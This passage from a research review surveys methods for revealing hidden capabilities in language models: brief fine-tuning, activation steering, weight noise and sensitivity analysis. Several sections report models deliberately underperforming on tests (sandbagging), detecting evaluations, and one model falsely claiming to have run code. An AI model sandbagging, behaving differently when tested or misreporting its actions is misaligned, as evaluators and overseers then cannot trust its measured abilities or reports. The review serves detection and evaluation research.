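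It measures how much information the model took from the training answers that also helps with new questions. For example, a model that guesses among four options has a loss of 2 bits per question, and training on 1,000 questions might reduce this to 0.2 bits. If the loss drops to 0.2 after the first five questions, the total loss above that final level is $5\times1.8=9$ bits. If it falls steadily over all 1,000, the total is about 900 bits. Both runs start and finish with the same loss, but the first looks much more like drawing out an ability the model already had. If the training answers are random, nothing in them helps with new questions, and the expected total is zero.

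*Bits That Count* applies this measure to language models and finds that drawing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to bring out much of a model's best performance.

Another way to limit the information is to train very few of the model's parameters. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to 50% of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 characters of text, which leaves little room for a new skill.

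Some of these gains may come from learning the answer format, so Donoway and colleagues recommend measuring loss only on the answer itself. The type of training also doesn't establish whether the model already had the capability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more likely.

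### Brief fine-tuning

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how much a single example can reveal about *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance on a test. One team prepared five models, two of which scored below their real level on some tests, and a second team had to work out which models these were. For each test, the second team trained the suspect model repeatedly on one correct solution from a stronger model and kept the highest-scoring version.

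This raised both underperforming models' scores to at least their real level, though the researchers ran the decisive test on one of them only after the exercise had ended. That model gained about 35 percentage points on a set of hacking tasks, although its original score was only 13 points below its real level. The extra 22 points probably came from ordinary weaknesses in the original test set-up, something in the example, or both.

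Models that were not sandbagging improved too. One of the five gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, and a separate reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained 10 points on part of the reasoning benchmark BIG-Bench Hard. Llama gained the same amount when the example came from a coding benchmark instead. The content of a coding solution is very unlikely to have helped it answer the reasoning questions, so its first score probably understated its ability too. Even with this evidence, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly.

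Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) was an exception to the idea that one example can't teach a model much. After training on one winning game, most models won nearly every time. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by repeating the moves they had seen. An evaluator who judged only by the small amount of training data would have mistaken this for a hidden skill that the models already had.

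The unrelated-data control can also fail, because a lack of improvement from unrelated data doesn't prove that the related data taught the model something new. Examples from other tests didn't raise the score of the model that underperformed only on hacking exercises, but an example from those exercises raised it sharply.

Evaluators measuring ability often don't need to know why the first score was low. Taylor and colleagues suggest that they may do better to bring every model up to its full performance than to identify those that are sandbagging. The retest should use fresh questions, because picking the best of many modified versions of the model on the same test inflates the score.

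In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on plain examples of a behaviour while updating only a random fraction of the trainable weights. They then divided the resulting behaviour score by the score from updating all of those weights. One test used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sometimes claims to have run code it had not run. Earlier researchers had found prompts that trigger these false claims, but none that make the model lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the trainable weights updated, the ratio was 0.64 for the false claims and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

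Updating all the weights erased the difference because the model learned all three behaviours, while updating too few taught it none of them. The useful range varied between experiments, and an auditor would have to find it without already knowing the model's tendencies. Qwen's developer has probably trained it against the comparison behaviours, anger and drug advice, which could make them harder to learn than false claims about code, regardless of the model's earlier tendencies. Kane and colleagues tested tendencies, not capability scores, so their results don't show how well the method would identify a hidden skill.

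### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations without changing its weights. If the vector comes from the model's own representations, steering seems less likely than fine-tuning to teach the model anything.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, used a similar method to find out when a model acquires an ability. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. In some of the five runs, the model drew these almost perfectly after about 8,000 training steps, while in others it never learned to. But when the researchers strengthened the internal signals for the relevant concepts, the models in all five runs could draw small blue circles from about 6,000 steps. Exaggerating the colour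 values in the input also produced them from about the same point.

Neither method worked on earlier versions of the same models. This is a strong control, because an intervention that supplied the ability should have worked on those versions too. In a test with photographs of faces, a model trained for 2 million steps never learned to respond correctly to requests for women wearing hats, but the researchers could produce such pictures by changing its internal representations. These were image generators with a few simple concepts, so the results don't show how often language models have abilities that prompts can't elicit.

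Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried a more elaborate version on language models. They studied nine pairs, each made up of a base model and a reasoning model built from it. They sorted the reasoning model's sentences into 5 to 15 types of step, such as checking a result, and trained a steering vector for each type. The base model then solved mathematics problems with the reasoning model running alongside. Where the two models' predictions for the next token differed, the reasoning model's activations determined which vector to add to the base model.

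For the four pairs whose reasoning model came from reinforcement learning, steering recovered an average of 76% of the accuracy gap between the two models. It recovered 11% for the five whose reasoning models had learned at least partly by imitating written reasoning. Three of the nine reasoning models came from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and they show the contrast on a 500-problem subset of the MATH benchmark:

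| Reasoning model | Training | Base model | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Imitation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% |

In tests on two of the pairs, random vectors of the same size made the base model worse, and using the right vectors for the wrong types of step recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap. The improvement therefore depended on which vectors the researchers used and when they applied them.

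Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while imitation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low recovery for imitation could instead reflect a weakness in how they trained the vectors. The stronger claim, that the base models already "know how to reason", also needs qualifying. The reasoning model decided what kind of step to take next, which is a large part of solving a problem. The vectors also involve substantial training. Fifteen vectors for a base model with 1,536 activations per layer contain about 23,000 trained numbers, within the range that recovered 95% of the gap in the parameter-counting study. An evaluator couldn't have used this method to forecast the reasoning model's abilities, because the method requires already having that model.

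A model can also represent something without being able to use it. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) took a steering vector from a base model's activations and added it to the reasoning model finetuned from it. This made the reasoning model backtrack and reconsider its steps, but adding the same vector to the base model did not have that effect. Someone who had looked only for the representation would have overestimated what the base model could do.

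If activation steering doesn't reveal an ability, that is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for drawing out hidden abilities, using models whose hidden abilities were already known. Fine-tuning worked best and prompts with worked examples did fairly well, but activation steering was ineffective.

### Random noise in the weights

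Fine-tuning requires examples of good answers, which may not exist for a new or dangerous task. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) proposed adding random noise to the weights instead. They reasoned that noise should seldom improve a model that is already performing as well as it can, but might disrupt whatever causes another model to underperform.

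Each model was tested with five random sets of noise at strengths from zero up to the level where its output became incoherent. The *improvement ratio* is the highest score with noise divided by the score without it. Average ratios ranged from 1.00 to 1.14 for models in their normal state and from 1.18 to 10.3 for models that were underperforming. In one experiment, the test setting gave Mistral Large a reason to score badly but did not instruct it to. Its accuracy on 30 school mathematics problems rose from 66.6% to 100% with noise.

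The ratio makes the two groups look more different than they are. A model that starts at 90% can't have a ratio above 1.11, while one that starts at 30% can reach 3.3. The ratio of 10.3 implies a starting score below 10%, which is worse than guessing on a test with four options. Noise that made such a model guess at random would raise its score to about 25% without recovering any ability. Taking the best score from many noisy versions also inflates the result by chance. If 500 versions each had an independent two-thirds chance of solving each of 30 problems, the best would typically score about 90%. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain Mistral Large's 100%, but it could account for many smaller gains.

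Taylor and colleagues repeated the method on their two underperforming models and found a much weaker effect. The average ratio was 1.094 on tests where the models underperformed and 1.038 where they did not. The difference was statistically significant, but individual results varied too much for an evaluator to rely on them.

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, then challenged the assumption that noise doesn't substantially help ordinary models. They added small amounts of noise to Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and found that the share of noisy versions that beat the original grew with model size. Most of these versions improved on some tasks and got worse on others. To use these gains, Gan and Isola generated thousands of noisy versions, selected the 50 that did best on a training set, and had them vote on each new question. The method also improved OLMo 3 7B,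 whose training data and methods are public, so they could check that nobody had trained it to underperform.

With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, this vote reached 86.7% on GSM8K. Of that, 19.0 points came from questions that the original model had solved but answered in the wrong format, and 12.3 from questions it had got wrong. The original score was therefore too low, but a clearer prompt might have recovered the points lost to formatting. The 12.3 points are better evidence that the noisy versions and the vote together could solve more problems than the original model.

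Changing the weights may not be necessary. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) left the weights alone and added a random bias to the scores from which the model chooses each token. On most reasoning tasks, this worked as well as or better than adding noise to all the weights. They attribute the gains to producing varied answers, selecting among the sources of those answers and taking a vote. An evaluator should therefore compare a noisy model with the original model, giving both the same number of attempts and the same voting procedure. If both improve equally, repeated sampling would have revealed as much as the noise did.

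### Models that detect a test

Mistral Large's low score depended on what the test setting implied about the consequences of doing well. More broadly, a model might detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which would make its score a poor guide to its performance in ordinary use. Researchers call the ability to detect a test *evaluation awareness*.

Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, looked for it in 11 open models. Manek built a probe for each layer from 203 pairs of prompts, one from a test and one from ordinary use, and applied it to 400 other items. The models also had to classify the same items in words. Some of the results were:

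| Model | Probe AUROC, best layer | Accuracy of the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.79 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.75 | 61.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.59 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.87 | 50.8% |

The probe's figure was higher for every model except Gemma 2 2B, but the two columns use different scales. If the probe's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to about 72% accuracy at the best cut-off, still far above the 47.5% that Qwen 2.5 3B achieved when answering in words. Other comparisons are less clear, partly because Llama 3.2 1B gave a usable answer to only 60% of the items. Choosing the best layer on the test items also favours the probe. With dozens of layers, a useless probe could reach an AUROC of about 0.56 by chance, close to the result for Gemma 2 27B.

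An evaluator who only asks a model whether it is being tested could therefore miss information that its activations contain. Larger models did not consistently have more of this information. The probe's AUROC fell with model size in the Gemma family and fluctuated without a steady trend in the Qwen family.

A probe can detect a signal that has no effect on the model's answers, and Manek did not alter the signal to see whether behaviour changed. To test whether the signal affects measured ability, an evaluator could strengthen or weaken it by steering and run a capability benchmark after each change. Repeating the test with random directions of the same size would show how much of any change in score came from disturbing the model in general. The evaluator would also need to check that steering had changed the signal, because otherwise an unchanged score might only mean that the steering had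 failed.

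## Sensitivity of internal components to small changes

*Sensitivity analysis* measures how much an output or an internal quantity changes when something else changes by a small, known amount. The gradient methods that did best in Pando are an example. Fine-tuning, steering and added noise usually make larger changes, which alter the model's answers. The effects of small changes roughly add up, so an evaluator who knows a model's response to a few of them can estimate its response to many combinations. Some researchers hope that a record of these responses can describe a model without a list of test questions.

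### Susceptibility

If a developer added slightly more computer code to a model's training text, some parts of the network would adapt more than others. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate this response without retraining the model. They call it a *susceptibility*, a term from physics for how strongly a material becomes magnetised in a weak magnetic field.

Let $q$ be the distribution of the ordinary training text and $q'$ the distribution of some other text, such as code. The mixture $q_h=(1-h)q+hq'$ contains a share $h$ of the other text. The method considers a cloud of possible models with weights $w$ near the trained weights $w^*$. Each has a probability proportional to

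$$\exp\left(-n\beta L_h(w)-\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right),$$

where $L_h(w)$ is the model's average loss on the mixture. The number $n\beta$ sets how heavily a high loss counts against a model, and $\gamma$ sets how heavily distance from the trained weights does.

For each component, such as an attention head, $\phi(w)$ is the rise in loss on ordinary text when only that component's weights change from their trained values. If $\langle\phi\rangle_h$ is the average of $\phi$ over the cloud, the susceptibility is

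$$\chi=\frac{1}{n\beta}\left.\frac{\partial\langle\phi\rangle_h}{\partial h}\right|_{h=0}=-\operatorname{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\Delta L(w)\big].$$

Here $\Delta L(w)$ is the model's loss on the other text minus its loss on ordinary text. The covariance is positive when $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ tend to be high in the same models. The two expressions are equal because adding the other text multiplies each model's probability by a factor proportional to $e^{-n\beta h\Delta L}$. Models with a high $\Delta L$ become less probable, and if they also have a high $\phi$, the average $\phi$ falls.

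Suppose the cloud consists of four equally likely models:

| Sampled model | $\phi$ | $\Delta L$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The averages are 0.25 and 0.7. Multiplying each model's two deviations from these averages and averaging the products gives a covariance of 0.0175, so $\chi=-0.0175$. With $n\beta=30$, the value Baker and colleagues used, a shift to 1% code should change the average $\phi$ by $30\times(-0.0175)\times0.01\approx-0.0053$. Reweighting the four models directly gives −0.0052.

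The approximation fails for large shifts. At 50% code, it predicts a fall of 0.26, but the true fall is 0.11. The predicted fall would make the average negative, although no model in the cloud has a $\phi$ below 0.1.

Real clouds are too large to list, so researchers sample them with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to each ordinary training step.

### Tables of responses

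Repeating the calculation for many components and kinds of text gives a *response matrix*. Each row represents a kind of text or a single token in its context, and each column represents a component. The text can come from ordinary documents, so nobody has to write questions or mark answers. If two heads respond strongly to repeated names and a third responds mainly to closing brackets, the first two probably have related functions.

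After the researchers subtract a component's average response, a negative value for a token suggests that the component helps predict that token, because changes to the component that make the token less likely also tend to raise the overall loss. A positive value suggests that the component hinders that prediction.

Baker and colleagues applied this to a language model with 3 million parameters and two layers of eight attention heads each. They looked for the patterns that explained most of the variation in the table. The largest pattern explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second, and mostly separated the starts of words from their ends. All the heads shared this pattern, so it revealed little about how they differ.

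The second pattern accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it separated the *induction circuit* from the other heads. This circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. After "Ada Quill" has occurred once, it helps predict "Quill" the next time "Ada" appears. Most other heads in the second layer predict simpler patterns, such as common short phrases. The separation appeared in all four models, which the researchers trained from different random starting points. Earlier experiments that disabled individual heads had already identified the circuit, so the result is a good check on the method, but the researchers also knew which small pattern to look for.

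Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, extended the method to Pythia-14M, an openly released model with 14 million parameters. They calculated how its attention heads responded to 780,000 tokens in context and grouped tokens with similar responses into 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and asterisks used for formatting fell into different clusters, while different variable names after a multiplication sign fell into the same cluster. The responses therefore depend on a token's role in the text and not only on the token itself.

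Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature found by sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders came from the larger Pythia-70M, so some mismatches may reflect differences between the two models. A match required only that a feature be unusually active on a cluster's tokens, so a matched cluster and feature may not represent exactly the same thing.

The clusters also remained coherent when Gordon and colleagues measured responses in larger Pythia models, up to 1.4 billion parameters. But a new search of those models found only 241 to 358 clusters. The researchers suggest several reasons, including noisier sampling and responses to more patterns at once. The number of clusters does not measure ability, since the larger models are presumably more capable.

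### How tightly the weights are constrained

The same cloud of models can show how freely the trained weights can change without affecting the model's predictions. Suppose a model has only two weights, which change by $u$ and $v$. Let $K(u,v)$ measure how much these changes alter its predictions. If $K(u,v)=(u+v)^2$, raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged.

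The *local learning coefficient*, $\lambda$, describes how quickly the set of acceptable changes shrinks as the tolerance $\varepsilon$ falls. In simple cases, the volume of the set where $K<\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^\lambda$. The model in this example has two weights but only one constraint, $|u+v|<\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This describes a strip whose width is proportional to $\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so the coefficient is 1/2. If $K$ were $u^2+v^2$, the acceptable changes would form a disc with an area proportional to $\varepsilon$, and the coefficient would be 1.

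The *Fisher matrix* contains the second derivatives of $K$ at the trained weights, where $K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It describes how steeply $K$ rises in each direction. For $(u+v)^2$ it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix has one direction with curvature 4 and one with curvature 0. In regular cases like this, $\lambda$ is half the number of directions with non-zero curvature. But the two measures can differ. Changing $K$ to $100(u+v)^2$ would make the Fisher matrix 100 times larger but leave $\lambda$ at 1/2. If $K$ were $u^4$, the Fisher matrix would be zero, but $\lambda$ would be 1/4.

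A component's susceptibility shows roughly how its estimated coefficient would change if the training text shifted. This is because the usual estimate of the coefficient $\lambda$ is $n\beta$ times the average rise in loss over the cloud, and $\phi$ is that rise for one component.

### Sensitivity and causal effects in Pythia-1B

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ji, Wang and Sun tested whether components that matter for a task have tightly constrained weights, as one might expect. They used Pythia-1B, whose 144 components are 128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. The task was to continue strings of nested brackets with the correct closing bracket.

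The researchers measured each component at 154 checkpoints saved during training. They found its causal effect by setting its output to zero and recording how much the model's predictions changed. They then asked whether changes in sensitivity between one checkpoint and the next matched changes in this effect. As a control, they also compared each component's sensitivity with the median effect across all 144 components. The table gives median correlations, after allowing for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the training step:

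| Measure of sensitivity | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the median effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature of the Fisher matrix | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Response to scaling the component's output slightly | 0.97 | 0.12 |
| Count of tightly constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The correlation of 0.51 is therefore mostly a trend shared across the model, and total curvature is a poor guide to which component is becoming important. Slightly scaling a component's output works much better. This is unsurprising, because setting the output to zero is a larger version of the same change, but it shows that a small change can predict the effect of a large one on the same component and inputs. The count of constrained directions, which is the measure closest to the learning coefficient, barely tracked the growing influence of the 26 components in the bracket circuit (0.09).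 Their influence grew mainly along directions that were already constrained, which does not raise the count.

Ji and colleagues also question whether the usual samples are local. In Pythia-1B, SGLD with standard settings moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions. A penalty strong enough to prevent this produced samples that reflected the penalty and contained almost no information about the loss. They instead drew random changes of a fixed size and checked that the predictions stayed nearly the same. When the changes were 2.5% of a weight's typical size, all 256 passed this check for 99.96% of the component-checkpoint pairs tested, compared with only 52% of pairs when the changes were 20%.

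Baker and colleagues had already named sampling quality as their method's main limitation. Ji and colleagues did not recalculate any susceptibilities, so it is unknown how many of the 510 clusters would remain under stricter sampling. Samples that stray may also contain useful information. In Pythia-1B, measures based on them tracked the formation of an internal signal for the distance to the last open bracket, which no local measure did.

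### Atlases for new inputs

Susceptibilities describe responses to a change in the training text, but evaluators usually want to know how an unchanged model responds to new inputs. In *Kernelized Parameter Sensitivity Atlases for Amortized Conditional Interpretability* (October 2026), Wiest, Ariq and Chowdhury estimate which of a model's parameters matter most for an input it has not processed before.

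The method first divides the parameters into groups and calculates gradients for a fixed collection of inputs. For each input, the *atlas* records each group's sensitivity, measured as its share of the total squared gradient. For a new input, the method finds similar inputs in the collection and averages their records, giving closer ones more weight. Suppose a new image resembles two stored images, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and a group's sensitivity is 60% for the first and 20% for the second. The estimate for the new image is $0.75\times60+0.25\times20=50\%$.

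To test the estimates, the researchers selected 0.1% of a model's parameters for each new input and measured how much small changes to them affected the output. They compared this with using the same selection for every input and with selecting parameters from gradients calculated for each input. The atlas closed 35% of the gap between those two methods for image classification, 47% and 50% for two forecasting datasets, and 33% for protein sequences. In a separate test on images, it closed 81% of the corresponding gap when choosing internal features to switch off. It processed 2,041 images a second, compared with 551, and used about a tenth of the memory.

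The atlas can miss differences between inputs that look alike in the representation used to compare them, and Wiest and colleagues prove that collecting more inputs cannot fix this. Its records also leave out the total size of the gradient, so two inputs can have identical records even if small changes barely affect the model's output for one and strongly affect it for the other. The atlas therefore estimates where the model is sensitive, and the study did not use it to predict whether the model would answer correctly.

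### Forecasts tested by retraining

Susceptibilities do support forecasts of how different training data would change a model. Wang and Murfet (2026) tested such forecasts in *Patterning* by retraining. In the 3-million-parameter language model, giving more weight to the tokens linked to the induction circuit made the circuit form sooner, and giving them no weight almost entirely prevented it from forming.

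They also used the bracket task in which a model can score perfectly in training by either counting brackets or checking that they nest. Theory predicts that learning will favour the rule with the lower learning coefficient when both have the same loss. Wang and Murfet measured how each training string affected the coefficients of models that followed each rule. They then added strings chosen to favour one rule and trained 100 new models on each dataset:

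| Training data | Mean accuracy on unfamiliar strings |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With strings chosen to favour counting | 0.4% |
| With strings chosen to favour nesting | 49.7% |

Both forecasts correctly predicted the direction of results on strings unlike any in the training data, but the second came true for an unintended reason. The added strings should have raised the coefficient of the counting models, but they lowered the coefficients of all the models, especially the models that checked nesting. The researchers suspect that the change was too large for a first-order approximation. They also needed models already known to follow each rule, which nobody has for a new ability.

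Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, made a similar forecast with a 15-million-parameter model that learned to generate grids in which a path of filled cells connects the bottom to the top. They used susceptibilities to predict that sparsely filled grids would teach connected paths best, and models retrained on more of these grids did learn faster. In a second model, which simulates colliding particles, a susceptibility changed sign at about the time the model learned to handle collisions. The researchers observed this match during training but did not use it to forecast the ability in a new model.

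*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) provides the closest link between sensitivity and benchmark scores. It studies a 9-billion-parameter *reward model*, which scores answers so that developers can train other models to produce better ones. Reward models often prefer long or heavily formatted answers. In the benchmark RM-Bench, the longer or more formatted answer is wrong on the Hard part and right on the Easy part.

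Wang and colleagues calculated how the loss on each part of RM-Bench would respond to extra weight on each of 74,508 training examples. They then reweighted the examples to improve the Hard results at the expense of the Easy ones, and retrained. Accuracy on the Hard part rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on the Easy part fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. This shows that the sensitivities were informative about scores, but the researchers used RM-Bench as both the target and the main test. They also tried several targets and strengths before choosing one, and consulted a second benchmark as they did.

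The change was so large that the theory could predict its direction but not reliably estimate its size. It also unintentionally lowered accuracy by 44.1 points on the Easy items that test whether a reward model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. The researchers traced most of this drop to 2,112 training examples in which the rejected answer was a short refusal. Restoring those examples' normal weight reduced the drop to 13.3 points. The original calculation used losses averaged across all subjects, so it could not reveal a collapse in one of them.

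### From sensitivity to success on an unseen task

No published study appears to have measured a model's internal sensitivities, used them to forecast its success rate on a task it had not attempted, and then run the task. The retraining studies come closest, but they forecast the effect of changing the training data rather than the performance of an existing model.

Sensitivity alone cannot provide such a forecast because it measures how quickly the chance of success changes, not how high it is. Suppose the chance of success is $p=\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the strength of some internal signal and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The sensitivity of $p$ to $z$ is then $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 whether the model succeeds 10% or 90% of the time. An evaluator would need some results from the model to tell these cases apart.

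High sensitivity does not necessarily indicate high ability. In Pythia-1B, the total curvature of a typical component fell by a factor of about nine before rising again late in training, while the model got better at closing brackets. The relationship between sensitivity and importance may also be specific to one kind of input. At the end of training, the ranking of components by learning coefficient had a correlation of 0.64 with their causal effects on artificial bracket strings, but 0.16 with their effects on brackets in natural text.

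The pattern of responses may be more useful than their size. According to Gordon and colleagues, a model separates two uses of a token only if it has learned the difference between them. If a model responded identically to a bracket that opens a function call and one that opens a list of options, it might do badly on tasks that depend on the distinction. This idea can be tested, but a model could separate the two uses and still fail such a task, for example because it cannot carry out the remaining steps.

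Comparing one model with another is also an obstacle. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, trained small models to add numbers modulo 97. At various checkpoints, Truong briefly tripled the strength of weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights, and measured the effect on test loss 500 steps later. Repeated trials from the same checkpoint gave similar results, so the response was stable enough to predict. Fifteen measurements of the weights, activations and gradients helped predict it within a training run.

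The same measurements were much less useful for finding checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike. They seemed to improve the matches by 16.1%, but 30% of placebo versions, which shuffled the extra information between runs, did at least as well. The experiment covers one tiny model and one kind of change, and its measurements were not susceptibilities. Still, evaluators face the harder task of matching across runs, because a new model always comes from a different training run. Truong also points out that the susceptibility framework does not address whether responses are reproducible when training continues.

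A proper test would start with many models, their responses to the same texts, and their results on a wide range of tasks. Researchers would fit a predictor to some models and tasks, record its forecasts for models and whole task families left out of the fit, and only then run those tasks. They would sample repeatedly to measure how much of each response was noise. The forecasts would also have to be more accurate than ones that take less work to produce, such as those based on loss, correctness probes or a few answers analysed with item response theory.

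The predictor could not compare components by position, because the fifth head in one model may not have the same function as the fifth head in another. Comparing which texts produce similar responses avoids this problem. Gordon and colleagues used this method to check their clusters in larger models.

Such a test would be expensive. Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of one response matrix is proportional to

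$$mC(T+kF),$$

where $m$ is the number of components, $C$ is the number of samples (about 100), $T$ is the cost of a training step, $k$ is the number of kinds of text and $F$ is the cost of running the model once on a batch of text. For all 384 attention heads, they paid about \$2,000 for one checkpoint of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model and \$5,000 for one with 1.4 billion parameters. At the second price, covering 65 models, as many as in the WILD dataset, would cost \$325,000.

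Baker and colleagues expect no fundamental obstacle in models of up to 10 billion parameters. The reward-model study went up to 9 billion, which took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia's B200 processors, but it measured how the whole model's benchmark losses responded, not how separate components did. Its example weights also worked in related models without new measurements. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B. Measuring a small model may therefore be a way to learn about a larger one from the same family with less computation. For leading closed models, outside evaluators would also need the model's weights and a sample of text similar to the training data.
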